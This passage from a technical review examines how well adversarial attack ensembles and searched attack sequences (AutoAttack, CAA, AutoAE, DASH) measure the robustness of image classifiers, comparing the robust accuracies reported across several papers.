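| PreActResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 38.8% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| XCiT-L12 (transformer), ℓ∞ | 40.3% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 41.9% |
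| WideResNet-28-10, ℓ2 | 16.1% | 17.2% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| PreActResNet-18, ℓ2 | 32.4% | 34.2% | 34.2% | 34.2% |
| XCiT-L12 (transformer), ℓ2 | 27.3% | 28.5% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues, ℓ∞ | 64.3% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 86.5% |

Under ℓ∞, APGD-T adds 1.5 to 3.6 points on the three robust models. FAB-T and Square then add at most 0.1 points (one image), although they account for most of the queries. On Xiao and colleagues' defense, Square adds 10.9 points, but FAB-T adds nothing. FAB-T relies on gradients to locate the decision boundary, and in the 2020 evaluation it did not break any images on this defense.

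The table shows the attacks without random starting points and without averaging over repeated gradient computations. Melis and colleagues also ran them with either option or both. Across all four settings, there were 24 combinations of robust model, norm and setting. FAB-T and Square broke additional images in only five of them, and never more than two images per combination. Changing the settings had a similarly small effect. On the transformer under ℓ∞, the success rate after APGD-CE and APGD-T ranged from 41.8% to 42.0% across settings, a difference of two images.

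The study used 1,000 images, so an attack that adds nothing in this sample could still have a true contribution of up to about 0.3 points. A result of zero therefore rules out a gain as large as the one on Kim and Wang's model, but not one as small as the 0.24 points on Mądry and colleagues' model.

The fixed order is a more serious limitation, because the study never measures APGD-T alone. The 1.5 to 3.6 points are the gain of APGD-CE and APGD-T together over APGD-CE, which is usually the weaker of the two. Melis and colleagues present this gain as an advantage of combining an attack with its targeted version, but APGD-T might have broken the same images without APGD-CE. The 2020 figures make this likely. On Carmon and colleagues' model, the other three parts together added one image to those that APGD-T broke, so APGD-CE added at most one. Besides using targets, APGD-T has a different objective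 from APGD-CE and makes nine runs instead of one, and the study doesn't separate these effects.

A fixed order also credits shared successes to whichever attack runs first. On Carmon and colleagues' model, APGD-CE alone leaves accuracy at 61.74% and FAB-T alone leaves it at 60.12%. If FAB-T ran directly after APGD-CE, it would lower accuracy by at least another 1.6 points, and APGD-T would seem to contribute much less. The zeros in the FAB-T column therefore mean that FAB-T is redundant once APGD-T has run, but they are little evidence of how strong it is alone. Running the parts in every order, or just publishing the image-by-image results, would show what each contributes.

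Some researchers already leave out parts of AutoAttack. Wang tested several highly ranked RobustBench models with APGD-CE, APGD-DLR and Square but omitted FAB, judging it much less effective than the others and no threat to these models. Wang kept Square because the defense under study contains a discontinuous step that makes gradients unreliable. The evaluation used 40 iterations instead of 100 and a quarter of the CIFAR test images, and its robust accuracies were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. Wang attributes the difference to borderline images that survive the shorter runs. If that is right, cutting iterations raised measured robust accuracy more than leaving out FAB-T would have on almost any of the robust models above.

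Adding more attacks hasn't changed the results much under ℓ∞ either. The 12,000-query ensembles in *Adversarial Frontiers* were on average 0.2 points weaker than AutoAttack on models that weren't used to design them. The comparison somewhat favors AutoAttack, since the ensembles were tuned for all perturbation budgets together and AutoAttack for one at a time. Still, if many images that withstand AutoAttack were vulnerable to a different kind of attack, these ensembles should have found some of them.

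### Randomized defenses

AutoAttack's largest gains over its own parts are on randomized defenses, which can classify the same image differently from one pass to the next. On a defense by Wang, Shi and Osher, the strongest part leaves 48.81% robust accuracy and AutoAttack leaves 45.56%, a gain of 3.25 points. On two models by Yang and colleagues, the gains are 3.8 and 3.3 points, though these were measured on only 1,000 images.

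Croce and Hein had to adapt the attacks for these models. At each step APGD follows the average of 20 gradients computed at the same image, a technique called expectation over transformation (EoT). They also replaced APGD-T's nine targeted runs with a single untargeted one. Square accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 passes. FAB is of little use because it stops on or very near the decision boundary, where a slight variation in the model undoes the misclassification.

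As a result, the parts are least diverse where the gains are largest. Square lowers the accuracy of Wang, Shi and Osher's model only from 82.39% on unaltered images to 78.61%. This agrees with the observation in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that randomized models are the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran neither Square nor FAB on Yang and colleagues' models, so the entire gain there comes from two APGD runs that differ only in their objective.

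The gain may therefore come mostly from repetition. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that repeating PGD typically lowers a model's accuracy by a few percentage points, about the size of the gains here. A second run of APGD-CE with new random numbers would be the natural comparison. The baseline is also weaker than on deterministic models, where APGD-T is available. On the Engstrom model, replacing five untargeted runs of APGD with the nine targeted ones lowered robust accuracy by 3.3 points, with no other attack added.

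The way AutoAttack chooses the best result could also inflate the gain. For each image, Croce and Hein classified the output of every attack five times, kept the output that the model misclassified most often, and then computed accuracy on the kept images. Suppose two attacks each produce an image that the model misclassifies half the time. Over five passes, the image misclassified more often will on average be misclassified 3.1 times, or 62% of the time. If the same passes are used for the score, robust accuracy on such images appears to be 38% instead of 50%. Using new passes for the score removes this bias. Croce and Hein seem to have used new passes, since they computed accuracy after the selection, but they don't say so explicitly.

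On Wang, Shi and Osher's model, the published standard deviation of accuracy between APGD-CE passes is 0.16 points, or 16 images. If the model's errors on different images are independent, about 1,000 images with an even chance of being misclassified on each pass would produce that much variation. Reusing the five passes on those images would lower the ensemble's robust accuracy by about 1.3 points. The effect could be up to twice as large if the variation came from more images with less even odds. So reuse could explain a good part of the 3.25 points, but probably not all of it.

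Luck can explain little of the ensemble's gain on another randomized model, JEM-10 by Grathwohl and colleagues. The model's accuracy under APGD-CE has a standard deviation of only 0.04 points, and the same calculation limits the bias to less than 0.2 points. The ensemble lowers accuracy by 1.77 points, from 11.69% to 9.92%. At least some of the gain on randomized models is therefore real, whether it comes from different attacks or from more attempts.

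Random outputs can also make an ensemble weaker than a single attack. *Diffusion purification*, a newer randomized defense, adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative model before classification. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) tested such a defense with both the standard four-part AutoAttack and a "rand" version for randomized models, which has only APGD-CE and untargeted APGD-DLR, both with EoT. The standard version was occasionally stronger, even though it is intended for deterministic models, so the paper reports the lower of the two accuracies.

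*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) traced part of the problem to the selection step. For each input, AutoAttack returns either the original image or the output of one of its attacks. On a randomized model, a single chance error can make it keep an image that the model usually classifies correctly. Correcting this step lowered robust accuracy by up to 10 points, to about the level already reached by one PGD attack with 20 steps and 10-sample EoT. The correction therefore moved the composition gain from negative to close to zero.

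*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found a similar shortfall on models that apply random transformations to each image before classifying it. The standard AutoAttack with 10-sample EoT was much weaker than a single EoT-based attack on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. It remained weaker even when an image counted as broken if the model misclassified it even once during the process. That rule should strongly favor the ensemble, because every additional attack gives the model more chances to err.

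When evaluating a randomized defense, it is better to improve the single attack first. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* recommends spending additional queries on averaging the gradient at each step, because an iterative attack needs a stable gradient to succeed and combining many failed runs doesn't provide one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests fixing the randomness to one value and attacking the resulting deterministic model. If the attack still fails, it has a fault unrelated to the randomness.

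### Not knowing which part will fail

The risk of choosing the wrong attack, the first reason for using AutoAttack, is still a good one. Comparing AutoAttack with its strongest part assumes that one knows which part is strongest, and nobody knows this before attacking the model. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses, not as the best possible attack, and for such a test the worst case matters more than the median gain.

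In the worst cases, a single attack greatly overestimated robustness. On one of Pang and colleagues' models, APGD-CE left a robust accuracy of 89.48%, while APGD-T and FAB-T both reduced it to zero. An evaluator who ran only APGD-CE would have concluded that this was by far the most robust CIFAR-10 model of its time. APGD-T's largest shortfall was almost 12 points, on Xiao and colleagues' defense, where Square was the strongest attack.

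This is a reason to run more than one attack, though not necessarily all four. On every deterministic model in the 2020 evaluation, the better of APGD-T and Square came within 4.3 points of the whole ensemble, and usually much closer. The gap was largest on the first Wang and Zhang model, where accuracy was 33.61% under APGD-T and 29.35% under the ensemble. Keeping the better result for each image could narrow these gaps but not widen them. APGD-T and FAB-T would be a poorer pair, because both rely on gradients and both did badly on Xiao and colleagues' defense.

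Melis and colleagues recommend APGD-CE and APGD-T for standard robust models and the full ensemble when an evaluator suspects gradient masking. But many evaluators rely on Square for the first sign of masking. Running Square on a small sample would often be enough. On Xiao and colleagues' defense, Square broke about 11% of images after the gradient-based attacks had failed on them, so it should break around 20 in a sample of 200. On the three robust models, it broke at most one image in 1,000.

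If Square breaks many additional images, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises examining those images to find out why the gradient-based attacks missed them. The cause may suggest a better attack for that defense, which can reduce robust accuracy well below what the ensemble reached.

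## Starting one attack where another stopped: searched attack sequences

When an attack in an ensemble fails on an image, its work is lost. It has usually made the model less sure of the right answer, but the next attack starts again from the original image. An attack sequence passes the changed image on instead. The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An attack that fails to break an image usually still moves it closer to a decision boundary.
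2. A later attack does better from that point than from a fresh start.
3. A sequence therefore breaks more images than an ensemble of the same attacks.

Mao and colleagues rely on this argument for CAA, citing Suya and colleagues' finding that some starting points near the decision boundary work better for an attack than the original image. That finding concerns black-box attacks with few queries, where a good starting point reduces the number needed. A white-box attacker with a few hundred gradient steps can get near the boundary from the original image, so a better starting point may save time without lowering the final robust accuracy.

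Mao and colleagues also give an example in which FGSM starts from an image that another attack has rotated and shifted. Running the two attacks in sequence produced a 26% higher error rate than an ensemble of the two. But the example doesn't show that the better starting point caused the increase, because rotating an image and then adding pixel noise produces images that neither attack could produce alone.

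### Inherited starting points and random restarts

The success of random restarts is a reason to doubt the second premise. Suppose an objective such as CW, which is positive only when the model is wrong, has two peaks near an image, one at −0.1 and the other at 0.2. A PGD run that climbs to the lower peak comes close to fooling the model but gets stuck, and further small steps from there don't help. A random start may land on the slope of the higher peak instead. If it does so 10% of the time, ten restarts have about a 65% chance of finding the higher peak.

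Croce and Hein take the success of restarts as evidence that an attack should search the whole permitted region. Their APGD takes large early steps to do this, but it also resumes from the best image found so far whenever it halves the step size, so a single run is already a kind of attack sequence.

The second premise is more plausible when the later attack has a different objective, because a peak under cross-entropy is usually not a peak under CW. But an ensemble that includes both objectives also benefits from the change of objective, so the inherited start has to provide a further benefit. Changing the objective can matter more than changing the start. On 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet models, Croce and Hein got lower robust accuracy from APGD with nine targets than from untargeted APGD with five random restarts, though the targeted attack also had more runs.

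On some models, the starting point may hardly matter. Mądry and colleagues' 100,000 restarts all ended at nearly the same loss, so neither random nor inherited starting points could improve the result much.

### How CAA finds a sequence

For ℓ∞ budgets, CAA chooses from six attacks and an "identity" operation that leaves the image unchanged. FGSM and PGD are the usual gradient attacks, MI is an iterative attack with momentum, and CW is PGD with the CW objective. SPSA estimates gradients from the model's outputs. The strongest of the six is MultiTargeted (MT), which runs PGD against nine wrong classes in turn, much as APGD-T does. The search works as follows:

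1. Fill three places, each with an operation A, a magnitude ε and a number of iterations t. The sequence is s(x) = A₃( A₂( A₁(x; ε₁, t₁); ε₂, t₂ ); ε₃, t₃ ).
2. Run it on 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Between attacks, clip or rescale the total change if it exceeds the overall budget, which Mao and colleagues call re-projection.
3. Score the sequence by L = −(number of images broken) + α(t₁ + t₂ + t₃), where lower is better.
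4. Use the scores to breed new sequences, and repeat.

Suppose the overall ℓ∞ budget is eight levels. If one attack raises a color value by six levels and the next raises it by another five, re-projection cuts the total increase from 11 levels to eight. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, re-projection would multiply a total change of length 0.8 by 0.625, shrinking every part by the same proportion.

The breeding uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with two competing goals, here success and few iterations. It starts with 20 random sequences and runs for 40 generations. In each generation, it produces ten offspring by splicing good sequences together and randomly altering some settings. It favors sequences that no other sequence beats on both goals. Other evolutionary attacks, such as the One Pixel Attack covered in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), evolve the perturbation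 itself.

The magnitude and the number of iterations can each take eight values, which makes 64 settings per operation. With seven operations, each place in the sequence has 448 options, so there are 448³, or about 90 million, sequences of three. Some of these are duplicates, because the identity has no settings and FGSM always takes one step. Without the duplicates, there are 329 options per place and about 36 million sequences, of which NSGA-II tries only 420.

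For ℓ∞ attacks, α is 0.001, so if the formula is applied as written, 1,000 additional iterations count as much as one unbroken image. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, object that the search returns a set of trade-offs between strength and iterations, and that the right weight for choosing among them is hard to determine. The user also has to fix the sequence length in advance.

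CAA's attacks may not make full use of the starting points they inherit. Mao and colleagues give them an automatic step size modeled on APGD's. APGD's first step, of size 2ε, pushes every color value with a nonzero gradient to an edge of the permitted range, regardless of where the value started. If CAA's attacks begin the same way, the inherited image matters only because its gradient determines which edge each value moves to and because the search can return to it later if it finds nothing better. CAA's PGD also uses random starts, which preserve even less of the inherited position.

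### The CIFAR-10 results and their baseline

Mao and colleagues tested two versions of CAA. For the transferred version, they searched for an attack sequence once, on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, and reused it on other models. For the direct version, they ran a new search for each model. The table shows robust accuracy on all 10,000 test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Model | Best single attack in the pool | Ensemble from the pool | CAA, transferred | CAA, direct | AutoAttack |
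|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTrain | 50.12% | 49.58% | 49.18% | 49.18% | 49.25% |
| Semi-Adv | 60.74% | 60.12% | 59.45% | 59.38% | 59.53% |
| TRADES | 52.01% | 51.51% | 51.19% | 51.10% | 51.28% |
| AdvPT | 55.23% | 55.02% | 54.82% | 54.69% | 54.92% |
| MMA | 41.85% | 41.56% | 40.87% | 40.69% | 41.44% |
| PCL | 0.84% | 0.73% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.28% |
| JEM | 9.12% | 8.33% | 7.47% | 7.28% | 8.15% |

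The first five models use some form of adversarial training. PCL, the defense by Mustafa and colleagues, has almost no robustness, and JEM has randomized outputs. On AdvTrain, the transferred sequence gains 0.94 points over the best single attack, 0.40 over the ensemble and 0.07 over AutoAttack. On Semi-Adv, it gains 1.29, 0.67 and 0.08 points over the same three.

MT was the best single attack in the pool, but a stronger one, APGD-T, already existed. Croce and Hein had published results for APGD-T alone on what appear to be several of the same models. Both papers report the same scores for FAB and AutoAttack to two decimal places, for example 49.81% for FAB and 49.25% for AutoAttack on AdvTrain, Engstrom and colleagues' model. The next table therefore compares results across papers.

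| Model | MT alone | APGD-T alone | CAA, transferred | CAA's gain over APGD-T (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTrain | 50.12% | 49.32% | 49.18% | 0.14 |
| Semi-Adv | 60.74% | 59.54% | 59.45% | 0.09 |
| AdvPT | 55.23% | 54.94% | 54.82% | 0.12 |
| MMA | 41.85% | 41.74% | 40.87% | 0.87 |

On AdvTrain and Semi-Adv, about nine tenths of CAA's apparent gain over a single attack comes from using MT as the baseline instead of APGD-T. APGD-T alone beats the ensemble from CAA's pool on these two models. MT and APGD-T each make nine targeted runs of 100 iterations, so APGD-T's advantage over MT doesn't come from more computation. MT's objective, unlike APGD-T's, does not divide by a second difference of logits, and their code may differ too.

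The remaining gain is about 0.1 points on three of the four models, or 9 to 14 images. On AdvTrain, five restarts of APGD-CE gained slightly more than that over a single run. The remaining gain is larger on MMA, but that model is less typical, since APGD-CE leaves its robust accuracy more than eight points higher than APGD-T does, compared with 2.4 points on AdvTrain.

In Mao and colleagues' tests, ODI-PGD, a single attack with 20 restarts, came within 0.2 points of the transferred sequence, leaving robust accuracy at 49.37% on AdvTrain and 59.61% on Semi-Adv, though it used more gradient evaluations than the sequence did. ODI-PGD begins each restart with ten steps that push the model's outputs in a random direction, so its starting points are chosen for variety instead of closeness to the boundary.

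### What the winning sequences contain

The transferred sequence runs MT for 50 iterations per target, then MT for 25, then CW for 125. MT, the strongest attack in the pool, thus fills two of the three places and uses 675 of the 800 gradient evaluations. CW adds an untargeted objective. Mao and colleagues report that combining MI and PGD gains little because the two attacks share the same principle and objective. That fits the diversity argument better than the starting-point argument, since PGD should benefit from MI's output if starting near the boundary matters most.

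The result was similar when Mao and colleagues ran CAA in a setting where the attacker must produce a particular wrong label. MT doesn't work there, so they searched over sequences of MI and PGD. Compared with PGD alone, CAA raised the success rate from 10.29% to 10.45% on AdvTrain, from 7.39% to 7.54% on TRADES and from 6.34% to 6.59% on AdvPT.

CAA's lead over the ensemble is also hard to attribute to chaining. The ensemble consists of MT, PGD and CW, while CAA's sequence replaces PGD with a second MT run, so the two differ in their attacks as well as their starting points. Because CAA counts successes at every stage, the first MT run contributes exactly as it would in an ensemble, and only the two later attacks can benefit from starting where another attack stopped.

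When Mao and colleagues searched for sequences of one, two, three, five and seven attacks, robust accuracy fell as the length increased, but for similar reasons this is weak evidence for chaining. Because CAA keeps intermediate results, a good search should never do worse when it allows longer sequences. The best sequence of two attacks, MT followed by CW, already has both objectives. The best sequence of five ended with PGD limited to 2/255 and a single FGSM step of 1/255, which can hardly change the image. Length mattered least under ℓ2, where Mao and colleagues say that another attack just means more optimization steps.

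The comparison of search methods shows how little chaining does when the attacks are badly chosen. These are the results on AdvTrain, where MT alone leaves robust accuracy at 50.12%:

| Search method | Robust accuracy under its best sequence |
|---|---|
| 100 random sequences | 52.09% |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.44% |
| Bayesian optimization | 50.02% |
| NSGA-II | 49.18% |

Two of the four methods ended with a sequence weaker than MT alone, although the search space includes MT followed by two identity operations. Random search had fewer tries than NSGA-II, and its settings were often poor. If it chose each of the eight magnitudes with equal probability, about two thirds of its sequences had no attack at the full budget. In *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022) avoid such sequences at the start of their search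 because these sequences perform far worse.

The results are also mixed when an attacker computes adversarial examples on one model and uses them against another. Mao and colleagues searched for attack sequences for this purpose and tested them on six pairs of architectures. The sequences beat the ensemble on five pairs, by 0.08 to 0.60 points, and lost on the sixth by 0.16. In Liu and colleagues' test of six other pairs, CAA's examples were weaker than AutoAttack's on every pair, by 1.2 to 4.1 points.

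### The same attacks, chained and unchained

To isolate the effect of the starting point, Sun and colleagues ran the same attacks with the same settings and changed only where each one starts. In their search, the starting point is itself a setting, so each attack can begin from the original image or from the output of any earlier attack. As in AutoAttack, an image drops out as soon as one attack breaks it, so successes at every stage count whether or not the attacks are chained.

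They first tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network with the attacks and iteration counts of CAA's published sequence: MT for 50 iterations, MT for 25 and CW for 125. Three attacks can be connected in six ways, depending on whether each later attack starts from the original image or from an earlier attack's output. Robust accuracy was 27.0% in five of the six, including the one where every attack started from the original image and the one where each started where the last one stopped. It was 26.8%, a difference of one image in 500, when the second MT run started from the first one's output and CW started from the original image.

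The other test used four attacks (MT, PGD, CW and MI) on a much weaker defense by Jin and Rinard. There are 24 ways to connect four attacks, and the fully chained and fully unchained versions again tied, at 3.6% robust accuracy. Of the arrangements with some chaining, five were stronger than the unchained version, by at most three images, and 12 were weaker, by up to seven. Robust accuracy averaged 3.95% when the second attack started from the first attack's output, compared with 3.65% when it started from the original image.

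Sun and colleagues emphasize the two best arrangements, which both reached 3.0%, as evidence that choosing the connections helps. But they picked these two from 24 arrangements after seeing the results on the same images, and a three-image advantage could easily be luck. Speed improved more consistently, with the fully chained version taking 15% less time in one test and 48% less in the other.

These tests used only two models and 500 images each. Their results make it unlikely that chaining gains several points on these models, but the tests are too small to rule out a gain of a few tenths of a point, which is as much as CAA gained over its ensemble on AdvTrain.

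Sun and colleagues' search did not clearly favor or avoid chaining either. For eight CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞, it selected full chaining three times, no chaining twice and a mixture three times. For a model with ordinary adversarial training, it selected MT with 100 iterations per target, followed by a single FGSM step from the original image. This sequence is nearly a single attack, yet it lowered robust accuracy to 50.6%, compared with 50.8% for AutoAttack and 51.0% for CAA's published sequence.

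### Why the gap is larger on ImageNet

Mao and colleagues also compared CAA with AutoAttack under ℓ2 and on ImageNet, with the following robust accuracies.

| Dataset and budget | Model | AutoAttack | CAA, transferred | CAA, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | AdvTrain | 69.26% | 69.22% | 69.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | MMA | 66.09% | 65.98% | 65.95% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 3 | AdvTrain | 36.3% | 35.18% | 35.07% |
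| ImageNet, ℓ2, 3 | AdvFree | 34.11% | 33.95% | 33.89% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | AdvTrain | 40.03% | 38.30% | 38.21% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | FD | 21.54% | 19.41% | 19.27% |

On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, the methods perform almost equally well. Croce and Hein report 69.24% for APGD-T alone on what seems to be the same AdvTrain model, so the transferred sequence breaks two more images out of 10,000. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, however, the sequence gains 1.73 and 2.13 points over AutoAttack.

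Mao and colleagues suggest that ImageNet leaves more room for well-designed attacks because it has more classes and larger images, and the attacks in the pool produce more varied adversarial examples there. This may be right, but these factors would favor ensembles as well as sequences. AutoAttack's APGD-T and FAB-T also try only nine target classes, leaving 990 untried on ImageNet. The winning ImageNet sequence runs MT twice and then untargeted PGD. If the second MT run chooses its targets based on the changed image, it may try classes that AutoAttack never does, but Mao and colleagues don't say how it chooses them.

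Liu and colleagues tested an ensemble whose attacks all start from the original image. It beat AutoAttack by 0.18 to 1.44 points on five ImageNet models, using 5,000 images, but its lead was less than 0.1 points on 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞. These results suggest that larger gains on ImageNet may not come from chaining. AutoAttack seems to leave more vulnerable images unbroken there, and a different ensemble can find some of them.

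Sun and colleagues' search, which can chain attacks, did not reproduce the two-point gap on three other ImageNet models. Robust accuracy under the search was 0.25 points higher than under AutoAttack on one model, equal on another and 0.37 points lower on the third. The comparison used only 400 images, so each image counts for 0.25 points.

Mao and colleagues also report ImageNet figures that can't come from a single run on the 1,000 images they say they used. Robust accuracies from such a run would all be multiples of 0.1%, but the reported figures include 40.03% and 38.21%. These may be averages over several runs, or the number of images may have been different. If AutoAttack and CAA ran on the same images, a gap of about two points is unlikely to be chance, but if the images differed, sampling error alone could produce it.

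### Later searches and re-runs

CAA's lead over AutoAttack is even smaller on more robust models. Liu and colleagues collected CAA's results on 13 models from RobustBench, with a separate search for each. CAA was stronger than AutoAttack on seven, tied on four and weaker on two. The differences ranged from 0.15 points in CAA's favor to 0.02 in AutoAttack's. The median was 0.01 points in CAA's favor, or one image. A search fitted to each model should have helped CAA, since AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model.

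Sun and colleagues re-ran CAA independently, with 500 images per dataset. They tested the published sequence and wrote their own version of the search, because Mao and colleagues had not released the search code. Their 20 comparisons cover CIFAR-10 under both norms and CIFAR-100 under ℓ∞. The published sequence was weaker than AutoAttack in 15 of them, tied in two and stronger in three. The sequences found by their own search were weaker than AutoAttack in 17.

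In 14 of the 20 comparisons, the published sequence and AutoAttack differed by at most 0.6 points, or three images. The other six involve three defenses on which APGD alone left robust accuracy at least 25 points higher than AutoAttack did under ℓ∞, a sign that their gradients mislead some attacks. The differences on these defenses were larger, but neither attack was consistently better. On Jin and Rinard's model, for example, the published sequence beat AutoAttack by 2.2 points under ℓ∞ and lost to it by 6.8 points under ℓ2.

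Sun and colleagues were promoting a competing search method, and their results for it differ between tables by as much as 2.4 points on one defense. Still, those results follow the same pattern. The method tied with AutoAttack on six of seven CIFAR-100 models and fooled the seventh on one more image. On Jin and Rinard's model under ℓ∞, it reduced robust accuracy to 1.8%, compared with 6% under AutoAttack.

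A newer method replaces the choice of one attack per stage with a blend. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, run ten attacks at each stage and pass a weighted average of their outputs to the next stage. With xᵢ for the output of attack i and aᵢ for its learned score, the average is

x_next = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ).

An average of adversarial examples may not be adversarial, since two examples on opposite sides of the original image can average back to it. The method therefore has to learn which blends work. It adjusts the scores by gradient descent to lower the model's confidence in the true class and the visible difference from the original, measured with a structural similarity index (SSIM). Nafi and colleagues chain the stages to escape poor local optima, which is another form of the starting-point argument.

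On one adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model, DASH had a success rate of 99.77%, compared with 79.14% for AdvAD, another attack designed to keep changes hard to see. But it is unclear how much of this gap comes from chaining. Each ℓ∞ attack in the pool has a budget of 7/255, and Nafi and colleagues constrain the final image by its SSIM score instead of an overall ℓ∞ budget. Several stages together can therefore change an image by more than the 8/255 that CAA and AutoAttack allow, which would raise the success rate even if the inherited starting points were no better than fresh ones.

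## Ensembles chosen by algorithm under a compute limit

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's four attacks and their settings by hand. If AutoAttack misses breakable images on strong models because that choice was poor, an algorithm that selects attacks from a larger pool should break some of the missed images. Two projects have tried this, AutoAE (2022) and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026). Both build plain ensembles in which every attack starts from the original image, so none of their gains can come from chaining.

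### The greedy rule

AutoAE, the method of Liu and colleagues, builds an ensemble one attack at a time:

1. Run every attack in the pool at several lengths on a set of selection images, and record which images each run breaks.
2. For each run, count the images it breaks that the ensemble does not yet break, and divide by the run's number of iterations.
3. Add the run with the highest ratio.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no run breaks a new image or the next addition would exceed a limit on total iterations.
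5. Remove any run if the ensemble also contains a longer run of the same attack.

Suppose there are ten images and three attacks of 100 iterations each, and the limit is 200 iterations.

| Attack | Images it breaks | New images at the start | New images after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 to 8 | 6 | – |
| B | 1 to 5 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 6 to 10 | 5 | 2 |

The rule adds A first because A breaks the most images per iteration. It then adds either B or C, since each would break two more images, and ends with eight broken. B and C together would have broken all ten, so the best pair does not always include the strongest single attack.

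Now suppose B needs only 50 iterations. It breaks 0.1 images per iteration, compared with 0.06 for A, so the rule picks B first. C would then add five new images and A only three, so the rule picks C next. The ensemble of B and C breaks all ten images in 150 iterations.

### Why each added attack helps less

Write Q(S) for the number of images that a set of attacks S breaks. Adding an attack never lowers Q, because an image broken once stays broken. This makes Q monotone. Q is also submodular, which means that if R contains all the attacks in S and perhaps others, then for any further attack a

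Q(R + a) − Q(R) ≤ Q(S + a) − Q(S).

Attack a adds only the images it breaks that no attack already in the set breaks, and the larger set R leaves fewer such images. In the example, C adds five images alone and two after A.

This holds for any ensemble on a deterministic model, including AutoAttack, but not for attack sequences such as CAA's. In a sequence, each attack after the first starts from the previous attack's output, so an attack that fails from the original image might succeed after another attack has run.

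Submodularity guarantees only that an attack's contribution cannot grow as the ensemble does, but on adversarially trained models the contribution shrinks very fast. The ensemble that AutoAE built for ℓ∞ starts with 32 iterations of APGD-CE. Liu and colleagues plot the robust accuracy after each addition but do not give the value for this first run. Croce and Hein's results for the same Engstrom model give an idea of it. There, 100 iterations of APGD-CE break 3,531 images, or 93% of the 3,778 that all of AutoAttack breaks. On the three newer robust models that Melis and colleagues tested, APGD-CE alone came within 1.1 to 3.6 points of the full ensemble while using about 3% of its queries.

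### What the 1 − 1/e guarantee promises

Liu and colleagues prove that the greedy ensemble breaks at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many images as the best possible ensemble of the same total length T. Suppose the best ensemble breaks g more images than the greedy one does so far. Adding all of its attacks would close this gap at a cost of T iterations. Because of submodularity, their separate contributions must add up to at least g, so at least one of them breaks g/T or more new images per iteration. The greedy rule picks a run that does at least as well. A run of length t therefore closes at least a fraction t/T of the gap, and after m additions with lengths t₁ to tₘ the remaining fraction of the original gap is at most

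(1 − t₁/T)(1 − t₂/T) … (1 − tₘ/T).

The lengths add up to T, so this product is largest when they are all equal. Its value is then (1 − 1/m)ᵐ, which is below 1/e, or about 37%. In the ten-image example m is 2, so the greedy rule had to break at least 75% of the ten images that the best pair breaks, and it broke eight.

The 63% guarantee is weak for measuring robustness. If the best ensemble for the Engstrom model broke the same 3,778 images as AutoAttack, a greedy ensemble could break as few as 2,389 and still meet the guarantee. Robust accuracy would then be about 63% instead of 49.25%, making the ensemble a much weaker attack than APGD-CE alone.

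The guarantee also applies only to the model and images used for the selection, and only relative to other ensembles from the same pool. If every attack in the pool fails on an image, the best possible ensemble fails on it too. The theorem therefore does not give a lower bound on a model's true robust accuracy or ensure that an ensemble chosen on one model will work on another.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues note that guaranteeing a larger fraction is NP-hard for selection problems of this type. This hardly matters for a pool as small as theirs, because a computer could check every ensemble from the stored results. For ℓ∞, each of the five attacks could be left out or run at one of eight lengths, which gives 9⁵, or 59,049, possible ensembles if only the longest run of each attack counts.

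### AutoAE on 45 defenses

AutoAE's ℓ∞ pool contained APGD with cross-entropy (APGD-CE), APGD with the difference-of-logits ratio (APGD-DLR), FAB, CW and MultiTargeted (MT). The ℓ2 pool also had DDN, which searches for the smallest input change that causes an error. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 iterations in total. They selected the attacks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using one Engstrom model per norm. These models ranked only 49th and 14th on their leaderboards. For ℓ∞, AutoAE chose 32 iterations of APGD-CE, 63 of FAB, 160 of APGD-DLR and 378 of MT.

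They then ran the two ensembles unchanged on 45 models from RobustBench. On all but one, the ensembles were at least as strong as AutoAttack and, where its results were available, CAA. The exception was a CIFAR-10 model on which CAA broke two more images. AutoAE set a new lowest robust accuracy on 29 models.

The improvements were mostly tiny, as the table shows. A positive difference means that AutoAE left lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack.

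| Models | Number | Test images | AutoAE's lead over AutoAttack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, first ten listed | 10 | 10,000 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, other ten | 10 | 10,000 | 0.04 to 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 15 | 10,000 | 0.00 on 11 models, 0.01 to 0.10 on three, 3.28 on one |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 5 | 10,000 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 5 | 5,000 | 0.18 to 1.44 |

On the 20 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞, the median lead over AutoAttack was five or six images. Several of the 29 records improved on the previous one by four images or fewer. Liu and colleagues took AutoAttack's figures from the leaderboard instead of rerunning it, so software differences could explain some of the smallest leads.

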